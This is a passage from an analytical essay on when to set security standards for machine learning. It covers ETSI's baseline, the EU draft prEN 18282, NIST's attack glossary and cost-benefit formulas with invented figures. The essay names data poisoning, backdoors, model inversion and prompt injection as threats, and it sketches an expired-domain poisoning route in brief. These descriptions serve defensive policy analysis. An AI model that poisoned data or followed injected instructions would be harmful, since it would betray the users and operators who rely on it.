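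Gilmer and colleagues treat data poisoning as a separate problem and don't discuss inversion, but similar doubts apply to both. The standard inversion test gives the attacker a full copy of the model, a large amount of similar data and an image generator. Abad and colleagues found that most backdoor defences had been tested only against attackers who could mislabel training examples, usually with a visible trigger. They consider attacks that leave labels correct more realistic.

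The main threat can also change. NIST published its first glossary of attacks in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. In 2025, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads, became a recurring problem in real products, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026). OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, put it first in its 2025 list of risks to language models. Companies that had spent their security budgets on complying with a strict inversion rule would have had less money left to defend against prompt injection.

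Gilmer and colleagues also explain how a defender can benefit from moving second. Once an attacker has settled on a method, the defender can collect examples of the attack and train a model to handle them. Spam filters have improved this way for decades, and this advantage is probably the best argument for reactive standards. It disappears when attackers adapt to each new model or when victims never notice the attack. So few incidents of inversion are known that a committee could wait for years and still have no examples to learn from.

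A committee can rule out the least plausible threats before anyone has been attacked. Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to describe at least one realistic case for each kind of attack they study, while accepting that some research should look ahead to hypothetical threats. Before requiring a defence, a committee could describe one plausible attacker, what that attacker would gain, and why an easier method wouldn't work. Poisoning training data through an expired domain, which anyone can buy for a few dollars, passes this test. Inverting a hospital's stroke model fails it if the attacker could copy the hospital's database instead, but might pass if the attacker is a customer who can query the model and has no way into the database.

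### Paperwork in place of security

A company can follow a process requirement and be no safer. For example, it could keep a complete log of data that has been poisoned. Some rules could even make security worse. Several experts at the 2022 workshop that Musser and colleagues reported on thought that weaknesses in AI attract so much attention that companies have strong reasons not to disclose them. Musser and colleagues add that companies may prefer not to find out about such weaknesses. If a standard required companies to list every weakness they knew of, but not to report how hard they had looked, the companies that looked least would have the shortest lists.

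Human oversight can become a formality too. Amer and colleagues argue that adding a person to approve each decision achieves little unless that person has the information, time and authority to object.

Musser and colleagues also think machine learning has so many uses that developers often can't learn from general standards how to check a particular model, or which defences against membership inference suit a particular product. They therefore urge governments to "move beyond standards-writing" and provide test beds (shared facilities for testing models) or help others audit models. Their example is the Face Recognition Vendor Test, a voluntary programme that developers can use to look for bias in their systems. For security, a government could choose a few high-risk uses and build tools that let suppliers attack their own models. Officials would also learn how vulnerable current products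 are and could track changes from year to year.

A test bed would deal with the paperwork problem better than delay would, because a hospital could ask a supplier for test results rather than a policy document. But somebody still has to decide what the test bed measures, and once the organisers publish an agreed test method, that method is a standard in the sense used here. The first version would be rough. In March 2025 NIST warned that there were no reliable benchmarks for judging defences against poisoning, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*.

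Participants in the workshop reported by Musser and colleagues opposed a comprehensive new law on liability for weaknesses in AI, because they thought the legal questions were still too poorly understood. But they agreed that work on addressing those weaknesses should begin at once, and they wanted US agencies to write concrete guidance on minimum security standards, so the report does not support waiting to act on security. Musser and colleagues also expected the problem to stay mostly unnoticed until long after attackers had succeeded, unless companies began to share information. If they were right, a committee that waits for wide exploitation may not recognise it when it comes.

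### The burden on small developers

Much of the cost of complying with a standard is the same for a small company as for a large one. If testing and documentation cost $200,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with $2 million in sales and 0.01% for one with $2 billion. Large companies can also more easily spare staff to sit on the committee that writes the standard, and some may welcome a rule that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

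One workshop participant said that adding a machine learning model to a product takes two lines of code, while adding defences "can take hundreds". Musser and colleagues found that very few standard software libraries supported common defences well, so small developers would have to write much of that code themselves.

A committee that made a backdoor defence compulsory for language models today would have to guess how much computing time it would need. Abad and colleagues found that researchers rarely report how long these defences take to run. Their own 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing time, or about an hour and a half each, but used models far smaller than those behind chatbots. Many of the defences also require extra models, often trained from scratch.

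Delay lowers this burden only if somebody makes the defences cheaper in the meantime. Musser and colleagues suggest spending public money on open-source security tools, and that spending could start before any standard exists. Some rules would then cost a small developer almost nothing. For example, if common download programs automatically recorded each web address and collection date, nobody would have to write a log by hand. Software can't remove the burden of differential privacy in the same way, because much of that burden is lost accuracy.

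### Slow withdrawal

A bad rule can outlive the evidence against it, as WEP and NIST's password rules did, especially once laws and contracts cite it.

NIST's vocabulary for attacks on machine learning shows that revision can be routine. The November 2026 draft by Hamin is the fifth version in seven years, counting drafts. A vocabulary is easy to revise because nobody has to rebuild a product when a definition changes. But NIST intends its vocabulary to inform other standards and practice guides, whose maintainers have to update each one separately.

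A committee could limit the damage by giving a standard an expiry date. If a leakage test lapsed after three years unless the committee renewed it, regulators couldn't keep relying on an outdated test through inertia. But a company might put off expensive changes, hoping the rule would lapse. Companies may already hesitate to prepare early for European rules, since the EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk AI systems.

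### A break-even rule

A simple calculation can weigh these costs against the harm that an early standard might prevent. Acting early is worthwhile if

p × r × H > C + q × S

The symbols have these meanings:

- p is the chance that attackers exploit the weakness widely before a reactive standard would take effect.
- r is the share of the resulting harm that the early standard would prevent.
- H is the size of that harm.
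- C is what companies spend on complying in the period before a reactive standard would have applied anyway.
- q is the chance that the early standard turns out to be wrong.
- S is the cost of switching to a better one.

The table uses invented figures in millions of dollars. In every row p is 0.2 and H is 1,000. The first two rows describe a demanding rule, such as a compulsory leakage test, and differ only in how well it works. The third describes a cheap record-keeping rule.

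| Early rule | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost | Act early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding rule, r = 0.3 | 0.2 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 60 | 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 | Yes |
| Demanding rule, r = 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.2 × 1,000 = 40 | 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 | No |
| Record-keeping, r = 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 10 | 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 6 | Yes |

The demanding rule breaks even when r is 0.25. Nobody can predict within five percentage points how much harm a new defence will prevent, and judging by the retests, early estimates tend to be too high. The record-keeping rule prevents far less harm but leaves more room for error, because its r could fall by 40%, from 0.05 to 0.03, before it stopped being worthwhile. If the committee could trust its estimates, it should still prefer the demanding rule in the first row, because its net benefit is 10, compared with 4 for record-keeping.

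The answer also depends on how likely wide exploitation is. With r at 0.3, the demanding rule is worth its cost only if p is above about 17%, and record-keeping only if p is above 12%. At 15%, only record-keeping is justified, and at 10% neither is, so a low cost alone doesn't justify a rule. Few incidents are public, so a reasonable person could choose a figure on either side of these thresholds, particularly for inversion.

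In the formula, r and q are linked, because a rule that turns out to be wrong will usually prevent less harm. So r has to be an average that includes the bad outcomes, and it can be negative. In the simulated warfarin trial, strict differential privacy raised patients' risk of stroke, bleeding and death. The formula also adds up costs to companies and harm to patients as if they fell on the same people. Someone who thinks irreversible harm to patients should count for more can give H a higher value, which favours acting early.

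Waiting can improve a rule if people use the time well. If a committee spends a year inviting attacks on its draft of the demanding rule, and this lowers the chance that the rule is wrong from 0.5 to 0.2, the expected cost falls from 50 to 38. The rule then becomes worthwhile even when r is only 0.2 and the harm prevented is 40. But attackers may also use that year, and the rule would come too late to stop some of their attacks. If the delay lowers p from 20% to 19% for this reason, with the other figures unchanged, the gain disappears.

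## Minimum requirements for every machine learning system

Even if a cheap record-keeping rule is worth having early, a committee still has to decide whether to set the same minimum for every machine learning system or demand more of a model that affects patients than of one that recommends shoes. European standards bodies are trying both. ETSI's December 2025 standard, EN 304 223, sets a minimum for every system in scope. Two other bodies have drafted a standard mainly for high-risk systems.

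### The case for one baseline

The developer of a shared component often can't know what other people will use it for. The same language model may write product descriptions for a shop and summarise notes for a hospital. A 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues showed that such reuse is common. If the requirements depended only on the final use, they might not apply to the developer who chose the training data, and any poisoning would carry over to the hospital. Recording where the data came from also takes one developer less work than it would take 500 customers to try to find out later.

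Many buyers don't know which security features to ask for. In *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, DSIT proposed the British code of practice on which ETSI based its standard. The paper also reported a survey of 350 businesses that used AI or were considering it. When asked whether they expected AI companies to build in any specific security features, 39% said no and 33% weren't sure. The survey covered only seven sectors, so it doesn't represent British business as a whole. Still, a supplier gains little from paying for a defence that its customers don't know about. With an agreed baseline, buyers can ask for the standard by name without knowing what model inversion is.

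But buyers who can't judge a model's security also find it hard to judge a supplier's claim to meet the standard. DSIT considered a form that AI companies would fill in for their customers, but dropped the idea because of the burden on companies and possible legal liability. It wanted industry to lead any certification scheme. When ETSI published the full standard, the companion document on checking compliance was still in development, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

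A common baseline could also spare companies from following a different list in each country. The British code grew out of guidelines that agencies from 18 countries endorsed, and *Secure AI Adoption* (2026), from Ireland's NCSC, maps ETSI's guidelines to a general security framework in an appendix. But agreement may not spread much further. One member of techUK, the British technology trade association, doubted that the US or China would accept a standard from a European body. Even in the EU, a company that sells high-risk systems may have to work with two documents.

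### The case for requirements that rise with risk

Many machine learning systems could leak or misbehave without doing anyone much harm. techUK's response to the British proposal, *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024), argued that developers and operators should identify each system's risks before deciding how the code applies to it. Otherwise they might have to apply every requirement to every machine learning feature in a product, and a phone can have dozens. One techUK member thought that logging inputs and outputs could harm privacy when a model runs on the owner's device, because that design is meant to keep the data there.

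Sorting systems by risk has its own costs, and whoever does it will sometimes get it wrong. Applying a requirement to every system is better than sorting them first if

k + m · h · (B − c) > (1 − h) · (c − b)

The symbols have these meanings:

- h is the share of systems in which an attack would do serious harm.
- c is the cost of the requirement per system.
- B is the value of the harm it prevents in a risky system, and b is the same for any other system.
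- k is the cost of sorting, per system.
- m is the share of risky systems that the sorting misses.

The left side is the cost of sorting, including the harm in the risky systems it misses, and the right side is the savings from exempting the other systems.

Suppose 10% of systems are risky, and a requirement's benefit is $50,000 for each risky system (B) and $500 for each other system (b). Sorting systems by risk costs $300 per system and misses a fifth of the risky ones. If a record-keeping rule costs $1,000 per system, sorting costs $1,280 per system on average, including the net benefit lost on the risky systems it misses, and saves only $450, so the rule should apply to every system. If a leakage test costs $20,000, sorting costs $900 and saves $17,550, so only systems identified as risky should have to take it. With these invented figures, the break-even cost of a requirement is about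 $1,900. Cheap requirements therefore suit a universal baseline much better than expensive ones.

### What ETSI requires of everyone

ETSI's standard sets out 13 principles, divided into 72 provisions. Provisions worded with "should" are only recommendations, so a company can ignore them all and still claim to follow the standard. The standard covers every system except those that academics build purely for research and that nobody will deploy.

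**Threat modelling (5.1.3-1).** Developers and operators shall analyse threats to their systems and manage the risks. But the sentence that names data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference uses "should", so a company could analyse only the risk of stolen passwords and still comply. A related provision requires operators to choose controls based on their cost and the company's own tolerance for risk. Everyone therefore has the same duties, but the strength of the controls can vary, much as techUK wanted. The weakness is that the controls depend on the company's tolerance for risk, although patients bear most of the harm in an inversion attack.

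**Limits on access (5.2.2-2).** Developers who let outside customers or collaborators query a model through an API, an interface for other software, shall apply controls against attacks that come through the API. ETSI mentions a query rate limit only as an example and gives no number, which seems sensible because the right limit depends on the model.

**Hashes (5.2.4-1.2).** Developers shall publish cryptographic hashes for any model components they make available to others. A hospital that downloads a model can then check whether anyone has altered the file since its release, but not whether the model was already poisoned. The provision doesn't clearly cover the pictures in a training dataset, where hashes would stop the expired-domain attack.

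**Records of public data (5.2.4-2 and 5.2.4-2.1).** ETSI requires developers to document their public training data, including how the model uses it, but only recommends recording the web address and time of collection. This is unfortunate, because developers need the date to identify pages collected after a domain changed hands, and making it compulsory would probably add very little work.

**Output evaluation (5.2.5-4).** ETSI recommends but does not require that developers evaluate a model's outputs to ensure that users can't reverse engineer the training data. This is the closest ETSI comes to a test for inversion. ETSI does require developers to test a model as part of a "security assessment process" before release, but it doesn't name any attack that the tests must include.

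Nearly all of these are process requirements, so complying with them shows little about how much a model leaks. The main outcome requirement, the duty to withstand attacks, has no threshold.

### The draft for high-risk systems

CEN and CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), draft prEN 18282, is more specific about the attacks. The two European standards bodies wrote it at the European Commission's request to support the AI Act's security requirement for high-risk systems. Providers of other systems can also use it.

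The draft has a set of measures for each kind of attack, and it groups those for data poisoning under five headings: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. "Control" means limiting the damage from an attack while the system keeps running, which is valuable when a backdoor has gone unnoticed. The same headings apply to confidentiality attacks, which include model inversion, membership inference and model extraction (copying the model).

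Separate clauses cover tests for resistance to poisoning, tests for confidentiality, and acceptance criteria, which define a pass. ETSI's baseline has nothing comparable. If the criteria specify an attacker and a maximum amount of leakage, auditors will have a common pass mark.

The drafters also define data poisoning more broadly than usual, to include data that a system looks up while answering. This would cover a chatbot that repeated false claims from the Pravda network after a live web search. However, their definition of confidentiality attacks still centres on the training data and the model's secrets, and doesn't clearly protect a patient whose record the developer never used.

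CEN and CENELEC accept that some techniques aren't mature enough for every system. If a technique isn't "reasonably attainable", the provider can use another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. For example, a hospital might find that differential privacy makes a dosing model dangerous, as it did in the simulated warfarin trial. The hospital could restrict access and round the model's results instead.

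The exception also gives a company an incentive to call a defence unattainable when it is only expensive. A reviewer would need to know the current research well to challenge that claim. But the draft does at least state the limits of the defences, and it does not guarantee protection against every attack.

### What the British consultation found

DSIT asked for views on its draft code between May and August 2024. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses, 68% from organisations. Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard, 11% opposed the plan and 9% didn't know. Between 83% and 90% of those who answered supported each of the 12 principles then in the code.

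techUK's response gives a different impression. Most of the members that contributed saw no need for a new national code. They wanted the government to apply existing security standards to AI first and then look for gaps, since AI is a kind of software. They also worried about how the code would fit with the government's separate codes for software vendors and for company governance.

Both accounts can be accurate. techUK has more than 1,000 member companies, but DSIT apparently counted a trade body's response once, however many companies it represented. The members that contributed to techUK's response may also not be typical of the rest. Everyone in both groups chose to take part, so neither result shows what companies in general think.

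Some opponents thought no new standard was necessary, while others wanted binding requirements immediately. Some techUK members doubted that a voluntary code would influence the companies that needed it most.

Respondents were less satisfied with the text than with the plan. Only 45% thought the code gave developers and others enough detail to improve security, while 32% thought it didn't. DSIT described the 45% as a majority. To avoid making the code prescriptive, it commissioned separate guidance instead of adding detail. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* provides scenarios and examples of practical solutions. The equivalent guide from ETSI (2025) is 74 pages long, while the standard itself is 16.

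The consultation changed several provisions that matter for inversion and poisoning:

- Publishing hashes went from a recommendation to a requirement.
- DSIT added the recommendation on evaluating outputs.
- It also added the duty to withstand attacks, using wording that "a few stakeholders" had suggested.
- Being able to restore a system to a known good state went from a requirement to a recommendation.
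- DSIT removed a requirement for developers to list attackers' possible motives and routes, including poisoning, and moved the content to the guide.
- It cut back the rules on red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Some respondents had found the rules too detailed and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming.

Removing the list of attackers' motives looks like a mistake. One techUK member had called the list too burdensome, but a page on who would attack a system and why takes little work to write, and it would help a company avoid spending money on implausible threats. The change to the requirement on restoring systems is easier to defend, because a developer with poisoned pretraining data may have no clean version to restore. Another techUK member also warned that an older version could be vulnerable to newer attacks.

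### Three systems under the baseline

Three examples show how ETSI's provisions would work. A hospital trains a stroke-risk model on its patients' records, and only its doctors use it. A small online shop trains a recommender on its customers' clicks and purchases. A small company trains a language model on web pages and releases it for anyone to download.

| Provision | Hospital risk model | Shop's recommender | Open language model |
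|---|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling (shall, but "should" for naming the attacks) | Useful | Useful if brief | Useful before release |
| Controls on an API (shall) | Idle; no outside users | Idle; no API for outsiders | Idle; people run their own copies |
| Hashes for components (shall) | Idle; the hospital keeps the model | Idle; the shop keeps the model | Useful against altered copies |
| Records of public data (shall, but "should" for address and date) | Idle; the data are private | Idle; the data come from customers | Very useful |
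| Output evaluation (should) | Useful, but optional | Little to gain | Useful only before release |
| Withstanding attacks (shall) | No clear pass mark | No clear pass mark | Impossible to guarantee |

Unused provisions do little harm because most of them apply only to companies that meet a condition, such as offering an API or using public data. The burden comes mainly from duties that apply unconditionally.

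#### The hospital

Ordinary security measures would help the hospital most. ETSI requires it to review who can reach the model and the data, to keep private training records only in the environments used for training and development, and to log what users do. These rules make it harder for an intruder to copy or alter the records.

These requirements offer less protection against a doctor who misuses a valid login. The API rule doesn't apply to the hospital's own staff, and an attack may need only a few queries, which would look like normal work in the log. Testing the model's outputs could show how much the doctor might learn, but ETSI only recommends it. If the AI Act classes the model as high-risk, the clause on confidentiality testing in the CEN and CENELEC draft would fill part of this gap.

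One of ETSI's definitions may also leave patients out. The standard recommends that developers and operators support "end-users" and "affected entities" after a security incident. The end-users here are the doctors, and ETSI defines affected entities as people and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or the decisions based on them. Read literally, that excludes a patient whose treatment depends on the model. This is probably a drafting error, but a hospital that followed the text closely could overlook the people a leak would hurt most.

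#### The shop

The shop's most likely attacker is a seller who opens fake accounts and clicks on their own products so that the recommender promotes them. One provision that fits this attack well requires developers to check and clean their data, and to do so again whenever they revise a model in response to user feedback. Even a simple check for new accounts that all click on the same few products could catch a careless attacker.

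Other duties seem excessive for such a system. The shop has to keep all its staff aware of the latest AI security threats, publish a policy for people who want to report flaws, and write and test plans for handling and recovering from incidents. It also has to tell users before it updates the model. If the recommender retrains every night, the shop would have to send a notice every day or post a permanent one that customers would soon ignore.

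The provision on cost and risk tolerance lets the shop choose cheap controls, but it doesn't exempt the shop from the plans and policies. Buying a recommender from a supplier would move the developer's duties to the supplier, but the shop would still have to investigate the supplier and test the system before using it.

A recommender can cause harm, since purchases can reveal a pregnancy or an illness. A shop that sells medicines has more reason to test its recommender for leaks than one that sells furniture. This supports adjusting requirements to risk, and it also shows that a category such as "recommender" is too broad to determine which requirements apply.

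#### The open model

For the language model, the records and hashes are worth having even if the developer does little else. If the developer learns from the records that it trained on a poisoned page, it can warn the people who downloaded the model, and they can use the hash to check which version they have.

Developers may not do this work without some pressure. Appel describes a 2022 study in which fewer than half of the models examined had a model card, a short document explaining what a model does and how its developer made it. Fewer than 20% of the cards had anything in the section on risks and limitations. Appel thinks the effort of writing the cards is an important reason. Even a complete card may not help with security, because existing formats don't cover it, so Appel proposes adding a security section.

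Other provisions can't work after the model is released. The developer can't limit queries to copies on other people's computers, monitor how those copies behave, or delete them when it retires the model. It can publish an update but can't make anyone install it. ETSI allows for some of this by requiring updates only "where possible" and noting that some of the developers' provisions are less applicable to open-source models. But the duty to withstand attacks has no exception, even for a model that anyone can download.

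An operator that chooses to use a poorly documented or poorly secured model shall justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add protective measures. Developers and operators shall also repeat evaluations on released models that they intend to use. These repeat evaluations may miss a backdoor, so they can't replace records of the training data, which only the original developer can make.

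### What compliance costs

The cost of meeting the baseline is still mostly guesswork. DSIT asked organisations whether it would have financial or other effects on them. Of the 65 that answered, 62% said yes, 15% said no and 23% didn't know. DSIT also asked for data, but very few organisations supplied any. techUK wrote that it was "not best placed" to answer. Respondents did say that skilled people might be hard to find, which could hurt a small company more than a large software company.

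DSIT nevertheless believes that the impact of a successful attack would outweigh the cost of good security. Companies are sure to pay that cost, but the attack may never happen, and the baseline might not prevent it.

ETSI's standards are free to download, whereas the German standards body DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft standard on high-risk systems, according to its *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026). A medical software company can easily afford that, but the price may deter independent researchers who could find faults in the text, as the price of the WEP standard once did.

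Companies that have adopted ETSI's standard could now provide better figures than the companies that had to guess in 2024. DSIT could ask a few dozen of them, including some small ones, to record the hours they spend on each provision. That would show which requirements take little enough time to apply to every system and which should apply only to the risky ones. Companies that volunteer to follow a standard probably find it easier than most, so the recorded hours may understate the work for others.

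## How standards for machine learning security have been made since 2019

ETSI's baseline for AI security went from first public draft to European Standard in 19 months. NIST took more than four years to finalise a glossary, and the EU is still waiting for a cybersecurity standard that it requested in May 2023. NIST began with definitions, the UK with voluntary advice that ETSI turned into a standard, and the EU with a legal duty. All three started while most of the evidence of attacks came from laboratories, so they partly show how setting standards early works in practice. The comparison is rough because a glossary is much easier to write than a pass-or-fail test for models.

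### The United States: definitions first

NIST released the draft glossary by Tabassi and colleagues on 30 October 2019 and took comments until 16 December, but never finalized it. It published a replacement draft in March 2023 and finalized that one ten months later, so for most of the four years between the first draft and the final version there was no new text to discuss. Disagreement over definitions was probably not the main cause of the delay.

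The editions differ in which attacks they cover and how they sort them. The 2019 draft was organised by type of attack, defence and consequence. Later editions also sort attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. This is more useful for designing tests, since anyone testing for inversion has to specify what the attacker knows. The January 2024 edition treated generative models, such as chatbots, separately from models that make predictions. In March 2025 NIST added an index with a code for each attack, so that other documents can cite a single entry. The November 2026 draft focuses on agents and adds a second index for them.

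In that draft, NIST also calls the document a "Super Intelligence (SI)" report, replaces the earlier editions' "AI systems" with "SI systems", and changes the series number from AI 100-2 to SP 2400-102. These changes do not alter what data poisoning means, but ETSI's standard and the AI Act still use "AI system", so a company that works with all three must translate between the two terms.

To revise its glossary, NIST publishes a draft, takes comments from anyone by email, and decides what to change. The current comment period lasts 39 days. The draft by Hamin and four co-authors lists their employers as NIST, Northeastern University, the UK's AI Security Institute and ElevenLabs, a company that makes AI voices, so readers who suspect bias can see where it might come from. NIST can work this way partly because nobody has to comply with a glossary, so a mistake in one edition is easy to correct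 in the next.

NIST has been slower to turn its definitions into security controls. In August 2025 it proposed "control overlays", which would adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses of AI, such as predictive models or agents. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. Six years after its first glossary, NIST had published final definitions but had not finalized either of these documents.

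So far, NIST's vocabulary does not seem to have caught on in later standards. Neither ETSI's standard nor the European draft for high-risk systems follows NIST's terms for inversion attacks. Both use "data poisoning", but researchers were already using that term before 2019. NIST's work may still have helped the European drafters understand the attacks.

### The United Kingdom and ETSI: advice first

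The UK government published its voluntary code on 31 January 2025, about eight months after it began consulting on a draft. In its press release, *World-leading AI cyber security standard to protect digital economy*, it promised to submit the code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. ETSI published its specification in April, less than three months later. That gave its more than 900 members little time to examine the text, so much of the outside scrutiny probably came from the earlier British consultation.

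Turning the specification into a European Standard took another eight months. The UK and ETSI had already followed the same path for connected devices, which took 27 months from the proposed code to the European Standard. That earlier experience may explain some of the difference.

The AI standard was also made quickly because it leaves the hardest questions open. A committee needs much less time to agree that systems must withstand attacks than to agree on how strong those attacks can be. The 19 months is therefore no reason to expect a leakage test as quickly.

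When ETSI (2026) announced the standard that January, the chair of its AI security committee said organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design. That claim is hard to reconcile with the standard's warning about remaining risk.

Changes now have to start at ETSI, because the UK government has promised to update its code to mirror the European text. Until it does, some companies may follow the January 2025 code and others the December standard, which differ slightly. ETSI also plans to add detail in separate documents. The first, a technical report on generative AI, is to include more prescriptive specifications where ETSI thinks they are necessary. Its announced topics include deepfakes, misinformation, copyright and confidentiality risks, but not data poisoning. Separate reports let ETSI respond to new attacks without revising the standard, but companies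 can comply with the standard without reading them.

### The European Union: the law first

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, a provider's measures must address data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), the draft standard meant to support these requirements, repeats this list almost word for word in its scope.

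A list in legislation is harder to revise than one in a standard, because Parliament and the Council have to agree on any change. This list doesn't mention generative models or agents. Because it isn't exhaustive, the standard's drafters were able to add a clause on threats to generative models, but that clause is about one page long, while the one on data poisoning is about two. NIST's newest draft concentrates on agents.

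The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, "well in advance" of the AI Act's adoption, according to its research centre, the JRC. Work therefore began from an unfinished law. The Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024, and in June 2025 the Commission replaced its request with one that matched the final text. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the new one of August 2025, which came only about two months after the revised request.

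The first deadline for the cybersecurity standard was probably never realistic. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the start of the project to 5 November 2024, less than six months before the standard was due. The draft was planned to reach the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies collect comments and vote, on 27 August 2025, but reached it on 7 May 2026.

### Shortcuts and postponement

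In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC changed their procedure to save time, as they explained in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would see each draft before the enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the drafters could skip the formal vote that normally follows. They would then leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version, which they would start immediately after publication.

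The shortcut in the October 2025 rules is risky for a security test because it lets CEN and CENELEC publish a test with a known flaw and correct it later. For example, a reviewer might show during the enquiry that a model can pass the poisoning test and still contain a backdoor, and the test could still be published. In NIST's post-quantum competition, by contrast, researchers found attacks on candidate algorithms before NIST published the standards.

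National bodies can still reject a draft. In February, the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported that the draft on quality management had failed to win the required approval in its enquiry. The standard came out later that year as EN 18286. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that it became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act in October 2026, when the Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal. The standard covers how a provider organises and checks its own work, so it doesn't set a limit on acceptable poisoning or leakage.

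By then the EU had postponed the duties themselves. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products that other EU laws already regulate have until 2 August 2028. Parliament's timeline dates the regulation's adoption to 29 May 2026, but Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, puts Parliament's vote in June. On either date, companies had less than ten weeks left before the old deadline, although they had known of the proposal since 2025.

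The regulation gives the missing standards as one reason for the postponement. Article 15(5) could have applied without a standard, with each provider proving compliance in its own way, but lawmakers did not enforce the duty before the details were ready. The duty has been in the law since 2024, but it has not yet obliged any provider to protect a model against inversion or poisoning. Some providers may have started preparing because of it, which would be a benefit, but it is hard to measure.

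### Where the cybersecurity draft stands

The German enquiry on prEN 18282 closed on 15 July 2026, according to DIN (2026). The result doesn't appear to be public. On 21 October, Parliament's timeline still listed every requested standard as under development, except the one on quality management. Publication of prEN 18282 is planned for 12 January 2027.

Providers get the presumption of compliance only after the Commission has assessed a published standard and cited it. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, already listed EN 18286 as published in July, about three months before its citation. If the cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, comes out on time and takes as long to be cited, that will happen in about April 2027, leaving providers less than eight months before the main rules apply. EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry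 to its citation, and at that pace prEN 18282 would be cited in May.

Seven or eight months may be enough to write policies and run tests, but it could be too short for a provider that has to retrain a model. Providers can read the draft now, but CEN and CENELEC warn that it may change without notice.

The European Commission could also refuse to cite the standard. In reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, it wrote that it would check whether the standards offer "a guaranteed level of protection" with regard to the law's essential requirements. The draft contains exceptions and doesn't guarantee protection against every attack. This needn't conflict with what the Commission wrote, because Article 15(5) requires measures suited to the circumstances and the risks. But a reviewer could reasonably object if the exceptions let a provider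 avoid most of the tests.

As of October 2026, the Commission had not even requested standards for general-purpose models, such as large language models. It points their developers to the voluntary Code of Practice instead, but following the code does not bring a presumption of compliance. This gap matters for data poisoning because high-risk systems built on a poisoned model can inherit its backdoor.

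### Criticism of the delay and of closed drafting

Raposo thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the EU only delayed its requirements in 2026, making changes that were "more cosmetic than real". Someone who thinks the requirements are reasonable can also object to the delay, because people assessed by hiring software will wait another 16 months for the protection that Article 15(5) was supposed to give them. *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, CEN and CENELEC's own account of a meeting with the Commission, calls the standards "long-overdue".

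The extra time could improve the cybersecurity standard if outsiders spent it attacking the proposed tests. There is little sign of that so far. The enquiry lasted about two months, the German edition of the draft isn't free, and the October 2025 shortcut lets the drafters put off dealing with whatever the reviewers found.

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman about the drafting process, arguing that a few large companies dominated the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the employers of the experts who write harmonised standards, make consultants name their clients, and open the minutes and working documents to the public. The group had earlier asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and one working group's minutes. The Commission replied that it held no documents showing the affiliations and did not receive the minutes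 directly.

In the inquiry, the Commission answered that standards bodies are private and independent, and that it may not interfere in technical content if the drafters follow EU law and the standard matches the legislation. It does monitor the work through reports that CEN and CENELEC must submit every six months, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts then in progress. Seven officials follow the committee as non-voting observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the AI Act. One of the other two works on cybersecurity and digital privacy policy, but the Commission describes both as less actively involved. That seems a poor arrangement for a security standard, although the AI Office has its own technical experts.

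The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on 25 November 2026 with her decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She found no maladministration, and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to bring in more civil society groups. She also encouraged the Commission to use its influence to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions, which the Commission is free to decline. Two days later her office announced the outcome as *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), a headline that could give the impression of a reprimand.

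Openness matters more for an early standard than for a reactive one. After Mirai, anyone could compare a proposed password rule with the list of passwords the malware had used. Readers of prEN 18282 have few incidents to compare it with, so they must judge the draft by its reasoning, its tests and its writers' interests. Knowing who employs the writers would help readers notice, for example, that a pass mark suits one supplier's product, though it wouldn't show whether a test works. NIST's glossary already names its five authors and their employers, but a committee with dozens of national delegations and observers is much harder to list.

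### Revision and adoption

The table sets out the dates and the ways each text can change.

| | NIST's vocabulary | UK code and ETSI standard | EU cybersecurity standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public draft | October 2019 | May 2024 | May 2026, three years after the request |
| First usable text | January 2024 | Code in January 2025, European Standard in December 2025 | Planned for January 2027 |
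| Time from draft to usable text | 4 years 2 months | 8 months for the code, 19 for the European Standard | 8 months if the plan holds; 3 years 8 months from the request |
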